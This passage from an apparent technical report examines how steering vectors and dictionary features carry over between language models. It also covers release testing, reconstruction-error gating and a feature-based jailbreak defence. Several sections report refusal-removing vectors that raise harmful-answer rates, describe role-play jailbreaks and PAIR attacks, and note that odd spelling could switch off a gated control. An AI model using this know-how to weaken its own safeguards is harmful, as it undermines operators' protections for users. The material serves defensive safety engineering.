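6. **Test the result** in the new model against no steering, a native vector (one computed in the new model itself) and a random vector of the same length. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) adds a useful control, a map fitted on wrongly paired concepts. If that map works as well as the real one, the correspondence between the models isn't what produces the effect.

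The text in the first step can be harmless. *PRISM* (2026), which moves directions between tool-calling models of different sizes, uses no harmful requests in the fitting. This is convenient, but if harmless text hardly varies along some direction, errors in that direction barely affect the fit, and the map may be badly wrong there. For the scam control, it would help to include honest emails about payments and news stories about fraud in the text.

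For the fifth step, Poppi, Cappelletti and colleagues (2026), in *Do Models Share Safety Representations?*, measure how far each model's activations typically lie from their average, then multiply the old strength by the ratio of the new distance to the old one. If the typical distance is 50 units in the old model and 200 in the new one, a push of 6 units becomes 24. In their tests, steering was weaker and less consistent without this correction. The scaled strength is only a starting point, so the builder still has to try several strengths.

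### What to do with the offset

Suppose the fitted map sends the point (x, y) to (4 − 2y, 1 + x). In the old model, the average activation is (3, 1) on scam requests and (1, 1) on ordinary ones, so the steering vector is the difference, (2, 0). The map sends the two averages to (2, 4) and (2, 2), so the matching vector in the new model is (0, 2). Using (2, 0) unchanged in the new model would shift activations at right angles to the matching vector.

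The offset here is (4, 1), and it cancels whenever the builder subtracts one mapped activation from another:

(Mu + p) − (Mw + p) = M(u − w)

A steering vector is a difference of this kind, and a feature's decoder direction is also a change to the activations rather than a position, so mapping either one should need only the matrix. Chen and colleagues leave the offset out, and Poppi and colleagues remove it by subtracting each model's average activation before fitting.

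Bello and colleagues keep the offset p, so their formula for the new vector is Mv + p. In the example this gives (4, 3) instead of (0, 2). Scaled to length 1, that is (0.8, 0.6), so each unit of steering moves the activations only 0.6 units in the right direction and 0.8 units sideways. The opposite vector, (−2, 0), would become (4, −1), so steering towards scams and steering away from them would both push the activations in mostly the same direction. A builder should therefore leave the offset out. Bello and colleagues' vectors worked anyway, perhaps because the offset was small compared with Mv, but they did not compare results with and without it.

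A clamp also needs the feature's encoder, which has to read the new model's activations. That takes a second map in the other direction, h_old ≈ N h_new + q. Putting this into the old encoder's formula gives

e · (N h_new + q) + b = (Nᵀe) · h_new + (e · q + b)

so the new encoder direction is Nᵀe and the new constant is b + e · q. Here the offset does matter. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) derives the same pair of rules for steering vectors and probes, which are simple classifiers that read activations. The two rules agree only if the map is a pure rotation. Additive steering needs just the first map, so it is easier to move than a clamp.

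### Tests within a model family

Bello and colleagues moved vectors between the chat versions of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. They used 128 harmless and 128 harmful prompts to compute a vector for removing refusals, then had GPT-4.1 rate 15 answers to harmful requests at each steering strength. In both directions, the transferred vector worked about as well as one computed in the receiving model. With only 15 answers at each strength, even a fairly large difference could have gone unnoticed.

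They also compared native and transferred vectors on 13 sets of multiple-choice questions about traits such as narcissism or willingness to use force. For each question, they measured how strongly the steered 9B model preferred one answer to the other. The correlation between the two kinds of steering ranged from 0.73 to 0.98. These correlations are weaker evidence than they look, because both sets of measurements include preferences the model had before steering. At low strengths, even a vector with no effect could produce a high correlation. Correlating the changes that steering causes would be a better test.

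In one experiment, they trained a map from the dictionary feature activations of Gemma-2-2B directly to the activation vectors of Gemma-2-9B, which gives each feature of the small model its own direction in the large one. For three features (capital letters, dogs and French), these directions steered the larger model better than vectors that had gone through the ordinary map. Three features is a small sample, but this method is also worth trying when moving a dictionary feature.

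Chen and colleagues ran a harder test on the base versions of the same two models. They computed a vector for each of 20 European languages, moved it to the other model, and counted how many answers to 163 English prompts were in that language. The table shows six of the languages.

| Language | Gemma-2-9B, native | Gemma-2-9B, transferred | Gemma-2-2B, native | Gemma-2-2B, transferred |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
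| German | 85% | 83% | 81% | 79% |
| Spanish | 80% | 69% | 74% | 69% |
| French | 9% | 69% | 83% | 77% |
| Swedish | 79% | 31% | 69% | 48% |
| Greek | 87% | 4% | 85% | 48% |
| Czech | 55% | 0% | 42% | 2% |

Averaged over all 20 languages, transferred vectors succeeded 22% of the time on the larger model and 29% on the smaller, compared with 32% and 54% for native vectors. Few individual languages were close to these averages. On the larger model, 11 of the 20 transferred vectors worked at most 1% of the time, and for six of those languages the native vector worked at least 17% of the time. The French row shows that a native vector can fail where the transferred one works, so native performance isn't always an upper limit.

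Vectors for languages that were common in a large sample of web text transferred better. If the same is true of other concepts, vectors for rare and dangerous requests could be among those that transfer worst. The test also used data from the new model, because Chen and colleagues fixed the activations along each vector at their average value on text in the target language and measured that value again after the transfer.

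On the chat versions, vectors for following formatting instructions transferred less well than vectors for languages. Chen and colleagues suspect that the cause is the special tokens that mark the turns of a conversation. They computed the vectors at the end of the prompt, right after such tokens, but fitted the map on web text without them. This is a reason for builders to fit the map on conversations in their service's own format.

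### Which features carry over badly

A map can also move a whole dictionary. Chen and colleagues converted the new model's activations to the old model's space, applied the old dictionary there, and converted the reconstruction back. These steps combine into a single dictionary for the new model, with no further training.

| Models | FVU in the original model | FVU after transfer |
| --- | --- | --- |
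| Pythia-70M to Pythia-160M | 17% | 52% |
| GPT-2 small to GPT-2 medium | 11% | 39% |
| Gemma-2-2B to Gemma-2-9B | 21% | 42% |

The transferred dictionaries leave two to four times as much of the variance unexplained. One reason is that a dictionary from a smaller model can't use all of the larger model's space. In the Gemma case, it can read and write in at most 2,304 of the 3,584 dimensions.

Going from small to large also did more harm in a test called model stitching, in which Chen and colleagues ran the first layers of one Gemma model and finished the computation in another. Starting in the 2B model and finishing in the 9B model raised the prediction loss to 3.28 nats per token, from 2.36 for the 9B model alone. Going in the opposite direction raised the loss only from 2.52 to 2.73. Upgrading to a larger model therefore moves the control in the harder direction.

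To find out which features survive the transfer, the researchers had a language model rewrite sentences, keeping the grammar but changing the topic. They classed features that were active on every version as structural, such as one for the last comma in a list, and the rest as semantic, such as one for animals. They then measured how closely each feature's estimated contribution to the next word matched before and after the transfer. In GPT-2, structural features mostly transferred fairly well, while semantic features tended to transfer either very well or very badly.

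A feature for scam emails would be semantic, so an average over the dictionary is a poor guide to how well it will transfer. Detection with transferred features is also uncertain. Without retraining, probes that used transferred Pythia features worked reasonably well on most of eight classification tasks but poorly on recognising programming languages and natural languages. Retraining the probes on the new model's activations fixed this. The features still carried the information, but the original probes no longer fitted them, and a clamp could fail in the same way.

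### Moving between families

Sudakov, Bar-Shalom and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Cross-Model Activation Alignments with Explicit Many-to-Many Layer Maps*, built each layer of one model from all the layers of the other, instead of assuming that each layer has one counterpart. Their method, MATCHA, mixes the layers using weights that depend on the prompt, then applies a projection and a small neural network. They trained it on about 1,000 prompts for each of the 42 ordered pairs of seven chat models. The models came from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families and had 1 to 8 billion parameters.

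MATCHA reproduced activations better than methods that use fixed layer pairs, especially between model families. Each layer drew mainly on a band of neighbouring layers at a similar depth in the other model, and keeping only the strongest of these made the results much worse. Relative depth is therefore a reasonable first guess for which layers to pair, but a builder who pairs single layers should try several pairings.

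For steering, the method takes the activations at the last token of the prompt, maps them into the space of the model that has the vector, applies the vector there, and maps the resulting change back. This change differs between prompts, so the operator can't save it as a single direction. Sudakov and colleagues used vectors that suppress refusals, so a high rate of harmful answers means the transfer worked.

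On HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, this rate ranged from 2% to 89% depending on the pair of models. Between Gemma-2-2B and the other six models, it was 55% to 84% in one direction and 2% to 26% in the other. Repeated runs on one pair of Qwen models averaged 44% with a standard deviation of 27 percentage points, so the result depended heavily on chance in training the map.

A plain neural network without the layer structure was much worse than MATCHA at reproducing activations. But it steered better on 26 of the 42 HarmBench pairs when both methods used the strength that suited the vector in its original model. Its average rate was also higher, at about 53% compared with 47%. A builder therefore has to compare maps by how well they steer rather than how well they reconstruct activations.

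A negative strength was supposed to suppress refusals, but for six of the 42 pairs MATCHA worked best on the validation prompts with a positive strength. Either the map had reversed the direction, or a large push either way was enough to break the refusals. In both cases, an operator who reuses the old sign without testing it might weaken the behaviour that the control should strengthen.

### From language models to image generators

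Poppi and colleagues tested the most distant transfer, from a language model to an image generator. They computed a safety direction in the language model from 1,000 pairs of prompts that differed in one unsafe detail, such as a man or a bloodied corpse lying on a pavement. They fitted maps between the two models on 27,000 harmless texts, then added the transferred direction in the part of the image generator that reads the prompt. The table gives the share of images that automatic detectors flagged as unsafe for 4,703 test prompts, with Llama 3.1 8B as the source model.

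| Image generator | No steering | Random vector | Native vector | Transferred, linear map | Transferred, rotation only |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Flux1-Schnell | 30.7% | 28.1% | 8.5% | 11.0% | 3.8% |
| Flux1-Dev | 28.6% | 29.9% | 9.6% | 12.4% | 3.5% |
| Qwen-Image | 38.4% | 22.2% | 16.3% | 17.1% | 8.7% |
| Z-Image-Turbo | 30.4% | 17.1% | 9.1% | 10.5% | 0.2% |

The linear map worked nearly as well as the native vector on every generator, without using any unsafe prompts on the new model. On the two Flux generators, the random vector had almost no effect, so the direction itself must matter there. On the other two, a random vector removed more than 40% of the unsafe images, which suggests that part of the benefit came from disturbing the generator.

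The rotation usually did more damage than the native vector, although it looks better. On Z-Image-Turbo, the rotation raised FID, a measure of how far images depart from a reference set, from 31.7 to 73.5, while the native vector raised it to 42.1. Flux1-Schnell was an exception, where the rotation produced fewer unsafe images than the native vector and a slightly better FID. In a video generator, the share of unsafe output fell from about 75% when steering towards unsafe content to about 7% when steering strongly away from it.

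These results are encouraging for transfer between different kinds of systems, but the systems were more alike than they sound. The steered parts are text encoders, and in Qwen-Image and Z-Image-Turbo these are Qwen language models. The task was also simpler than keeping a chat model from writing a scam over several turns, because the vector only had to suppress visible content in one image.

### What the tests leave out

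None of these experiments moves a working control from one commercial release to the next. The language-model tests use models with at most 9 billion parameters, either different sizes from one family or open models from competing developers. A new commercial release may change the training data, the architecture and the safety training at once.

A change of tokeniser remains a problem for controls that act on every token. If two models share a tokeniser, the builder can match their activations token by token, but if one splits "phishing" into two tokens and the other into three, there is no obvious pairing. Sudakov and colleagues avoid this by using only the last token of the prompt, and Poppi and colleagues by averaging over the whole prompt. Neither approach shows that the map is accurate in the middle of an answer, where an every-token control mostly acts. Bello and colleagues list different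 tokenisers and model families as open questions.

When Bello's and Sudakov's teams tested safety vectors on language models, both removed refusals. That may be easier than adding them, since even random vectors weaken refusal in some models. A control that has to stop scam emails needs evidence that vectors can add refusals. Except for *PRISM*, which tests tool-calling models, the experiments use single prompts, so they provide little evidence about agents that work through many steps, where small errors could add up.

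It is also unclear whether transferred vectors have worse side effects than native ones. Poppi and colleagues measured image quality, but mostly at a fixed strength, where one vector may push harder than another. The language-model tests did not check whether transferred vectors cause more wrong answers or needless refusals. For a fair comparison, a builder could adjust the strength of each vector until the model refuses the same share of scam requests, say 90%, and then measure its accuracy and how often it refuses to write honest marketing emails.

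### What it costs to build afresh

Transferring a single plain steering vector to a new model is more work than rebuilding it there. Bello and colleagues' refusal vector needed 256 prompts, and Braun found that about 150 pairs were usually enough. Training the map took about 200 minutes on one machine, after both models had processed the 10 million tokens.

Training a dictionary takes much more computation. Chen and colleagues estimate that training 32,768 features for one layer of Pythia-160M on 4 billion tokens took 1.2 × 10¹⁷ arithmetic operations. The computation per token grows roughly with the length of the activation vector times the number of features. One layer of Qwen3.5-27B, with vectors of 5,120 numbers and about 80,000 features, would need roughly 17 times as much computation per token as the Pythia layer. Running the model to collect the activations adds to this.

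Starting from a transferred dictionary reduces the compute needed to train one for the new model. Fitting the map took about 1% of the operations needed to train the Pythia-160M dictionary. Even counting the map, training from the transferred features reached about 90% of variance explained with 30% to 50% fewer operations. This is a net saving only if the smaller model already has a dictionary, because training that one took 8.2 × 10¹⁶ operations, more than the transfer saved. For small dictionaries, fitting the map can take more operations than it saves. Dead features also tend to carry over.

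Transferring features may also help someone who maintains a control. The transferred features moved less during training than randomly initialized ones, so feature 22,373 in the new dictionary may still be related to feature 22,373 in the old one. Chen and colleagues did not test whether such features keep their steering effect.

An operator can avoid training a dictionary by using a public one. The Qwen team's *Qwen-Scope* (2026) covers every layer of seven Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models, with about 32,000 to 128,000 features per layer. Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope 2, a similar collection for its Gemma 3 models, in December 2025. An operator choosing between several open models has a good reason to prefer one with a public dictionary.

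The collections don't always match the model in service. Six of the seven Qwen-Scope models are base models, and only the dictionaries for Qwen3.5-27B come from the chat version. For the other six, an operator has to check that the dictionaries fit the chat model, as after any fine-tuning. *Qwen-Scope* also demonstrates steering with individual examples, such as suppressing a Chinese-language feature that had made the model slip into Chinese in an English answer. These examples show that steering with features can work, but they don't measure how often it fails.

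### When to transfer

If the team can run its contrast sets on the new model, it should first compute a native vector. If a public dictionary is available for that model, the team should also search it for a feature. Both methods avoid the errors of mapping the old control onto the new model. The prompts and test results saved with the old control make the search much shorter.

Transfer is the better choice when the contrast sets can't be used on the new model, for instance because the people who run it aren't allowed to handle the unsafe examples. Poppi and colleagues designed their method for this situation. Transfer is also worthwhile when a team has dozens of directions to move, since one map works for all of them at a given pair of layers, or when the team has to train a large dictionary anyway and already has one for a smaller related model.

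A map can also help with a rebuild. The team can use it to translate the old feature's direction into the new model, then look for the features in the new dictionary with the most similar decoder directions. These won't all steer well, but they give the team a short list to test alongside the features that the contrast sets pick out. A feature that both methods find is a good one to test first.

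## Release tests, live checks and fallbacks

Once a control works on the new model, the team has to decide whether to release it, and later has to notice if it stops working. Both are easier if the team chooses its tests and passing thresholds before seeing any results.

### Freezing the release

The team approves one combination of model and control, so it freezes the record it has kept since choosing the feature. That record covers the model, dictionary, feature, layer, strength and grading instructions. The team adds anything else that can change an answer, such as the numerical precision of the weights, the system prompt and the sampling settings, along with the test prompts and the limits a release must meet.

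Precision belongs on the list because providers often quantise a model, which means storing its weights with fewer digits to make it cheaper to run. Glass and colleagues cite earlier work in which quantisation restored knowledge that a model had learned to suppress, though they did not test quantisation themselves. It makes sense to test a quantised copy the same way as a fine-tuned model.

The test prompts must stay out of the fine-tuning data. Otherwise the model may learn to refuse those particular requests, and a good result would be weak evidence that it refuses others.

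### What to repeat after each change

| Change | Repeat | May skip | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dictionary retrained, old direction and encoder kept | Tests of any monitor or live check that uses the new dictionary | All other tests | The control makes the same edits to the same model |
| Dictionary retrained, control moved to a new feature | The strength search and every test with steering on | Runs without steering | The model is the same, so its saved unsteered answers still count |
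| Model fine-tuned | Every behaviour test, with and without steering, and the encoder readings for a clamp | The feature search, if the old control passes | The old direction often still works, but its effect may have changed |
| Model replaced | Everything, including the choice of feature, layer and strength | Writing new test prompts and grading rules | The old measurements belong to a different activation space |

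After fine-tuning, checking that the direction or edit is still in place can't replace the behaviour tests, because the behaviour an edit suppressed can return while the edit stays in the weights. If the team changes the model that grades answers, it should also regrade the saved answers.

### How many tests a failure rate needs

If a control fails on a share p of requests, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives the 95% upper bound, which is close to

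3 / n

3,000 clean trials are compatible with a failure rate of 0.1%, or 1,000 failures in a million requests. Lowering the bound to one failure in a million would take 3 million clean trials. One failure raises the 3 in the formula to about 4.7, and two raise it to 6.3. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains that drug safety specialists use the same rule to put an upper limit on the risk of a side effect that nobody had during a trial.

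Passing a small test without a failure is little evidence that failures are rare. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, considers a test of 520 prompts, the size of a well-known benchmark. A model with a harm rate of 0.1% would pass without a failure 77% as often as a model with half that rate, so a pass barely helps to tell the two apart.

The trials also have to include enough scam requests. If 1 in 500 requests to the email service asks for a scam, a random sample of 3,000 contains only about six. The team should sample scam requests separately and multiply the failure rate on those requests by their share of the traffic.

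Answers to the same prompt tend to succeed or fail together, so running 100 prompts 30 times each doesn't give 3,000 independent trials. Repeated runs are still useful for finding failures that a single run misses. In *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026), the estimated failure rate was near zero with few samples per prompt and levelled off only after a moderate number.

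The failure rate also depends on whether broken text counts as a failure. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) ran 90 prompts 100 times each on several models. One model produced gibberish in 6% of its answers.

**Repeated attempts.** A control with a 1% failure rate has a 5% chance of passing 300 trials without a failure. If a team tries 14 settings with that failure rate, using fresh prompts each time, there is about an even chance that at least one will pass. The team should plan the number of attempts in advance and use a stricter bound for each.

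Another option is a bound that stays valid however often the team checks the results. In its simplest form, the team picks a failure rate u that it wants to rule out and keeps a score that starts at 1. Each clean trial multiplies the score by 1 + u, and each failure multiplies it by u. If the true failure rate is u or higher, the score has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20, so the team can stop testing and rule out u once it reaches 20. For u = 1%, this takes 302 trials if none fail.

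In *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, Li, Hays and colleagues (2026) build on this idea to bound the chance that the next answer contains a kind of failure nobody has seen yet. This suits side effects because a team can't list them all in advance. They tested the method on artificial data and records of coding agents, but not on steering.

**Forecasting rare failures.** Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, get more out of each prompt by measuring the probability p of a bad answer instead of recording a single pass or fail. They convert it to a score,

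ψ = −log(−log p)

and take the ten highest scores in the test. Among the riskiest prompts, the logarithm of the share of prompts above a given score falls roughly in a straight line as the score rises. Extending that line predicts how risky the worst prompt will be in a much larger set. When they used 900 prompts to predict the risk in 90,000, 86% of the misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten. An operator could compute the same scores with steering on, though nobody seems to have tested this.

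### Replaying real conversations

All of these methods work best when the test prompts resemble live traffic. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI builds such prompts from real conversations with the current model. The team cuts each conversation off after a user's message and has the new model write the next answer. A grader with fixed instructions counts 20 kinds of misbehaviour, and the team repeats the count on live traffic after release.

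Forecasts for three GPT-5-series releases were mostly within a factor of two to five of the real rates. For GPT-5.4, they were no better on average than assuming that rates had not changed since the previous model, but they were better than that assumption for most behaviours whose rates had changed by at least half. The worst forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 answers for a behaviour that occurred 35.2 times per 100,000. Most of that error came from differences between the test environment and the live one.

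For a steering control, the team can generate each answer once with steering and once without. The forecast errors suggest leaving a wide margin below the service's highest acceptable failure rate.

### When an attacker chooses the inputs

Suppose that 1 in 10,000 scam requests gets past the control. A test of 3,000 random scam requests has a 74% chance of finding none that do. An attacker who finds one can send it repeatedly or publish it, and the failure rate on those requests may be close to 100%. The bound of 3/n no longer applies, because it assumes that live requests come from the same source as the test prompts. Kaur argues more generally that a harm rate depends on the model, the prompts and the grader together, so choosing the prompts differently changes the rate.

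Attackers can also keep trying. If each attempt has an independent 0.1% chance of success, an attacker who makes 1,000 attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

For tasks with several steps, the risk also depends on whether the agent keeps its progress after a failure. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a dangerous four-step task on which an AI agent has failed ten tests of each step. If every failure sends the agent back to the start, this record is enough to keep the chance of completing the task below 1% for up to 169 attempts. If the agent keeps its progress, the record is enough for only 10 attempts. Both figures assume that a step is never easier in use than it was in the test, whatever has happened before. An attacker who learns from failed attempts can break that assumption.

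Red-teaming, in which testers try to defeat the control, is better evidence here, provided the testers break weak controls more often than strong ones. In an illustration from Kaur, a campaign breaks 90% of weak systems and 10% of strong ones. If the campaign fails to break a system, the odds that the system is weak fall by a factor of nine. With random prompts, it would take about 4,400 harmless results to shift the odds between harm rates of 0.1% and 0.05% by the same factor. A team can estimate its testers' success rates by giving them controls it knows to be weak.

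### A live check based on reconstruction error

Some inputs will differ from anything in the tests. One proposed live check measures how well the dictionary reconstructs each input's activations and skips steering when the error is too large. For one activation vector x, with μ the average vector,

FVU(x) = ‖x − x̂‖² / ‖x − μ‖²

Chatzoudis, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Interpretability*, tested this on CLIP, a model that matches images to text. Their method strengthens all the features that are active on an image. With b₀ as the decoder's constant vector, r as the reconstruction error and α as the strength, the new vector before rescaling is

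x + α(x − b₀) − αr

The middle term is the intended push, and the last term is an unwanted push from the error. Since b₀ is close to the average vector, the unwanted push is about √FVU times as long as the intended one. This ratio was about 0.46 on CIFAR-100, a set of everyday images, where the FVU was 0.21. On the bird photos of CUB-200, where the FVU was 1.93, the ratio was 1.39, so the unwanted push was longer than the intended one.

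They trained one dictionary on images from the first three datasets in the table. They then set the threshold so that 90% of the training images from CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet fell below it.

| Images | Accuracy without steering | Always steered | With the FVU check | Share steered with the check |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-100 | 61.1% | 64.6% | 64.3% | 99.9% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 56.6% | 59.7% | 59.3% | 85.0% |
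| CUB-200 (birds) | 51.8% | 48.8% | 51.8% | 0.0% |
| Aircraft | 24.9% | 18.6% | 24.9% | 0.0% |
| Food101 | 80.7% | 81.1% | 80.7% | 0.0% |
| Flower102 | 63.7% | 64.1% | 63.7% | 0.1% |
| Caltech101 (objects) | 78.5% | 79.7% | 78.4% | 2.3% |
| SUN (scenes) | 51.8% | 45.8% | 51.8% | 0.1% |
| EuroSAT (satellite images) | 31.6% | 30.8% | 30.4% | 54.2% |

The check prevented losses of 3 to 6 percentage points on birds, aircraft and scenes, but only by turning steering off almost entirely. It also lost small gains on food, flowers and Caltech101.

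On the satellite images, the check allowed steering on about half, but accuracy fell further than when every image was steered, so it was selecting the wrong ones. A good reconstruction therefore doesn't guarantee that steering will help. The results for looser thresholds are also inconsistent. On Tiny-ImageNet, skipping 0.7% of the images appears to lower accuracy by 1.1 points, which is impossible unless the runs differed in some other way.

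### What is unknown for language models

*At the Edge of Understanding* (Suresh, Stanley and colleagues, 2026) provides the closest evidence. It combines reconstruction error with a measure of how unusual the active features are into a score for detecting unfamiliar text. On a small model trained only on clean children's stories, a threshold on this score was 99% accurate at separating clean text from text with typos in 80% of its words. On Llama 3.1 8B, a detector based on the number of extra active features distinguished successful jailbreaks from failed ones only 68% of the time. Suresh and colleagues did not use either measure to decide when to steer.

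It is also unclear how to apply the check to text. In the CLIP study each image gives one activation vector, but a conversation gives one per token, so the operator has to choose between an average, a maximum and a separate decision for each token. Newlines and start-of-text markers can have very large errors even when the input is harmless. A low overall error doesn't show that the encoder has measured the clamped feature correctly, and with additive steering, a high FVU shows only that the input is unusual.

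Other proposed gates use different signals. *Right Token, Right Time* (2026) includes gates based on how uncertain a language model is about the next token. *Dr. No* (2026) steers models that process images and text towards declining to answer. It sets the steering strength once per input, using a few related features. The threshold is halfway between those features' average values on examples the model should answer and on examples it shouldn't.

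An operator could first run the FVU check without acting on its results, to see whether steering fails more often on the inputs the check would skip. The operator also needs to set the threshold again after fine-tuning, because fine-tuning can raise the error on ordinary requests.

### When skipping is safe

Skipping steering is a safe fallback only if another safeguard then applies. Skipping it returns the image classifier in the CLIP study to its usual accuracy, but the unsteered model in the email service may write the scam.

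Suppose the unsteered model complies with 40% of scam requests, the control lets through 1% of those it steers, and the check skips 5%. The overall failure rate is

0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 40% = 2.95%

About two thirds of the failures come from the skipped requests. If a second safeguard stops 90% of those failures, the overall failure rate falls to 1.15%. Without a second safeguard, an attacker who learns that odd spelling turns off the control can raise the rate to 40%.

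The second safeguard could be a fixed refusal, a separate classifier or human review. A fixed refusal is the safest, but users with unusual, harmless requests will get it too. The team should test whichever safeguard it chooses on the skipped requests, since these may also be hard for a classifier.

The team also needs a fallback for the whole release. The previous model with its own control is the natural choice, because the team has already tested them together. If there is a sudden rise in the share of skipped requests, or in failures among graded live answers, the team should review the release or return to that version.

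### An invented release

In a hypothetical release with invented numbers, an email company fine-tunes its model on a year of support chats. The company's safety control clamps a scam feature at zero. On a saved text sample, the layer error between the old and new feature readings is 0.12, below the limit of 0.25, so the team keeps the old feature and encoder.

The plan allows two attempts, each with 1,000 new scam requests and a 97.5% upper confidence bound on the failure rate. A check on the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) runs during the tests, and a separate classifier handles skipped requests. Every figure in the table is a count out of 1,000.

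| Measure | Limit | Current release | First update | Second update |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Scam emails without the control | – | 200 | 300 | 210 |
| Scam emails with the control | Upper bound of 40 | 20 (bound 31) | 36 (bound 50) | 22 (bound 33) |
| Scam emails written only with the control on | 5 | 2 | 8 | 2 |
| Extra refusals of honest marketing emails | 20 | 11 | 14 | 12 |
| Correct answers lost on multi-step problems | 30 | 15 | 18 | 16 |

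In the first update, the clamp prevents 272 of the 300 scam emails but causes 8 new ones among the 700 requests the model would otherwise have handled safely, an anti-steering rate of 1.1%. Side effects are within their limits, but the update fails on both the total number of scam emails and the number caused by the clamp.

The team first tests a stronger clamp on a separate set of prompts. It stops more scams, but the model gives 60 fewer correct answers. The 8 new scam emails all involve fake refund notices, and the team finds several hundred messages in the support chats that pressure customers about payments. The team removes these messages and fine-tunes the original model again. This update passes the test on the second set of requests.

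Red-teamers still get a scam email in 6 of 20 campaigns. The company releases the update, starting with 5% of traffic, but keeps its sending limits and human review of bulk mail because the clamp won't stop a determined attacker. The service gets about 2,000 scam requests a month. If live requests resemble those in the test, the company can expect about 44 scam emails a month, or 66 at the upper bound.

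After the full release, the team grades 500 live scam requests and finds 14 failures. It expected 11 based on the test, so the difference could easily be chance. If the team had found 30, it would have gone back to the previous release.

### Who can run such a control

Steering requires access to a model's activations. The developer of a closed model has this access, as does anyone who runs an open model on their own machines. Most customers of a closed model receive only text, so they can't add a clamp or measure FVU unless the provider allows it. Suresh and colleagues had the same limit with OpenAI's models, so they could measure how typos affected the models' accuracy but not how typos affected their features.

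A customer can still count scam emails, needless refusals and wrong answers. To measure how much steering changes these counts, the customer would need the provider to run the same prompts with the control off. Asking for a fixed model version and advance notice of changes to the model or the control also helps, because the customer can then rerun the tests before switching.

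## Which safety jobs steering can do

The email company in the invented release kept its sending limits and human reviewers because its clamp couldn't stop a determined attacker. Enforcing a rule on every live request is the most demanding job for steering. Developers also steer models in tests before release and look for directions that a monitor can read without changing anything. Different failures matter in each job, so a method too unreliable to enforce a rule may still be good enough for a test.

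### A jailbreak defence built from many features

O'Brien and colleagues' refusal clamps stopped many unsafe requests but made the models much less accurate. Assogba, Cortellazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators*, looked for a cheaper defence by selecting features differently. Their method, CC-Delta, doesn't look for features that are active during refusals. It looks for features that change when someone puts a harmful request inside a jailbreak:

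1. Run the model on a harmful request alone, and on the same request inside a jailbreak such as a role play.
2. For each feature, take the average activation on the words of the request in both versions, ignoring the words of the jailbreak, and subtract the second average from the first.
3. Drop features that differ in more than 95% of the pairs, because they probably reflect the jailbreak's format, and features whose differences have no consistent sign.
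4. Rank the rest by the size of their median difference divided by its standard deviation, and keep the top n.
5. While the model runs, shift each of these features by its average difference Δ, multiplied by a strength α.

Suppose a feature averages 4 on the words "write a scam email" alone and 1 on the same words inside a role play. Its Δ is 3, so steering adds 3α units of the feature's direction. This moves the activations back towards what they are for the plain request, which the model would usually refuse.

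Because the shifts don't depend on the current activations, they add up to one fixed vector:

x′ = x + α(Δ₁d₁ + Δ₂d₂ + … + Δₙdₙ)

The operator can compute this vector once and then run the service without the dictionary. Adding it takes less than 0.1 milliseconds per token, compared with 0.9 to 2.2 milliseconds when the dictionary also runs.

Assogba and colleagues tried the method on four chat models with public dictionaries. They selected features using five jailbreaks and tested on twelve, including six that rewrite the request completely. Each cell below gives a safety score, where 100 means no answer gave harmful help, followed by a score on IFEval, a test of following instructions. For both steering methods, the table shows results at the safest setting that lowered no ability score by more than 10 points.

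| Defence | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 53.9 / 65.7 | 56.2 / 81.1 | 67.5 / 84.5 | 53.3 / 80.2 |
| Safety prompt | 60.1 / 67.7 | 63.8 / 80.6 | 77.3 / 84.8 | 64.1 / 82.0 |
| Difference of means | 60.4 / 55.9 | 70.1 / 73.1 | 67.4 / 84.4 | 57.3 / 71.5 |
| CC-Delta | 63.3 / 56.4 | 70.5 / 71.9 | 74.1 / 77.7 | 70.4 / 72.8 |
| Latent adversarial training | 91.3 / 44.6 | 99.3 / 25.7 | 99.8 / 17.4 | 79.5 / 76.5 |
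| Filter on requests | 82.2 / 65.7 | 84.3 / 81.1 | 82.5 / 84.5 | 78.9 / 80.2 |

CC-Delta beat the difference of means by 13 points on Qwen and 7 on Llama, but by less than half a point on Gemma-2-9B. These results come from a safety task and are better evidence for dictionary features than AxBench's. Assogba and colleagues think earlier studies got weak results partly because they steered with only a handful of features, since their own defence often needed tens or hundreds.

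CC-Delta compares less well with other kinds of defence. A prompt reminding the model to behave responsibly did better than CC-Delta on Llama and 3 to 7 points worse on the other models. The prompt hardly affected instruction following, while CC-Delta lowered it by 7 to 9 points. Latent adversarial training fine-tunes a model to answer safely even when something disturbs its activations. It badly damaged three of the models, but it made Qwen safer than CC-Delta did and harmed its abilities less.

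The filter was OpenAI's moderation service, a separate classifier that checks each request. It scored 8 to 19 points higher than CC-Delta on every model. However, the filter's ability scores are those of the undefended model, so they don't count any harmless requests the filter would block.

Stronger steering raised CC-Delta's safety score to about 99 on all four models, but it lowered the fluency score from about 100 to between 0 and 20. Most of the answers probably scored as safe only because they were unreadable.

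### An attacker who adapts

The twelve jailbreaks are fixed in advance, but in a harder test called PAIR, another language model reads the target's answers and rewrites the request up to twenty times. The table gives safety scores, and the number in brackets is the largest drop allowed on any ability score.

| Defence | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
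| None | 22.0 | 19.4 | 17.3 | 17.3 |
| Difference of means (25 points) | 48.4 | 22.4 | 18.3 | 27.5 |
| CC-Delta (10 points) | 29.6 | 25.2 | 32.0 | 36.4 |
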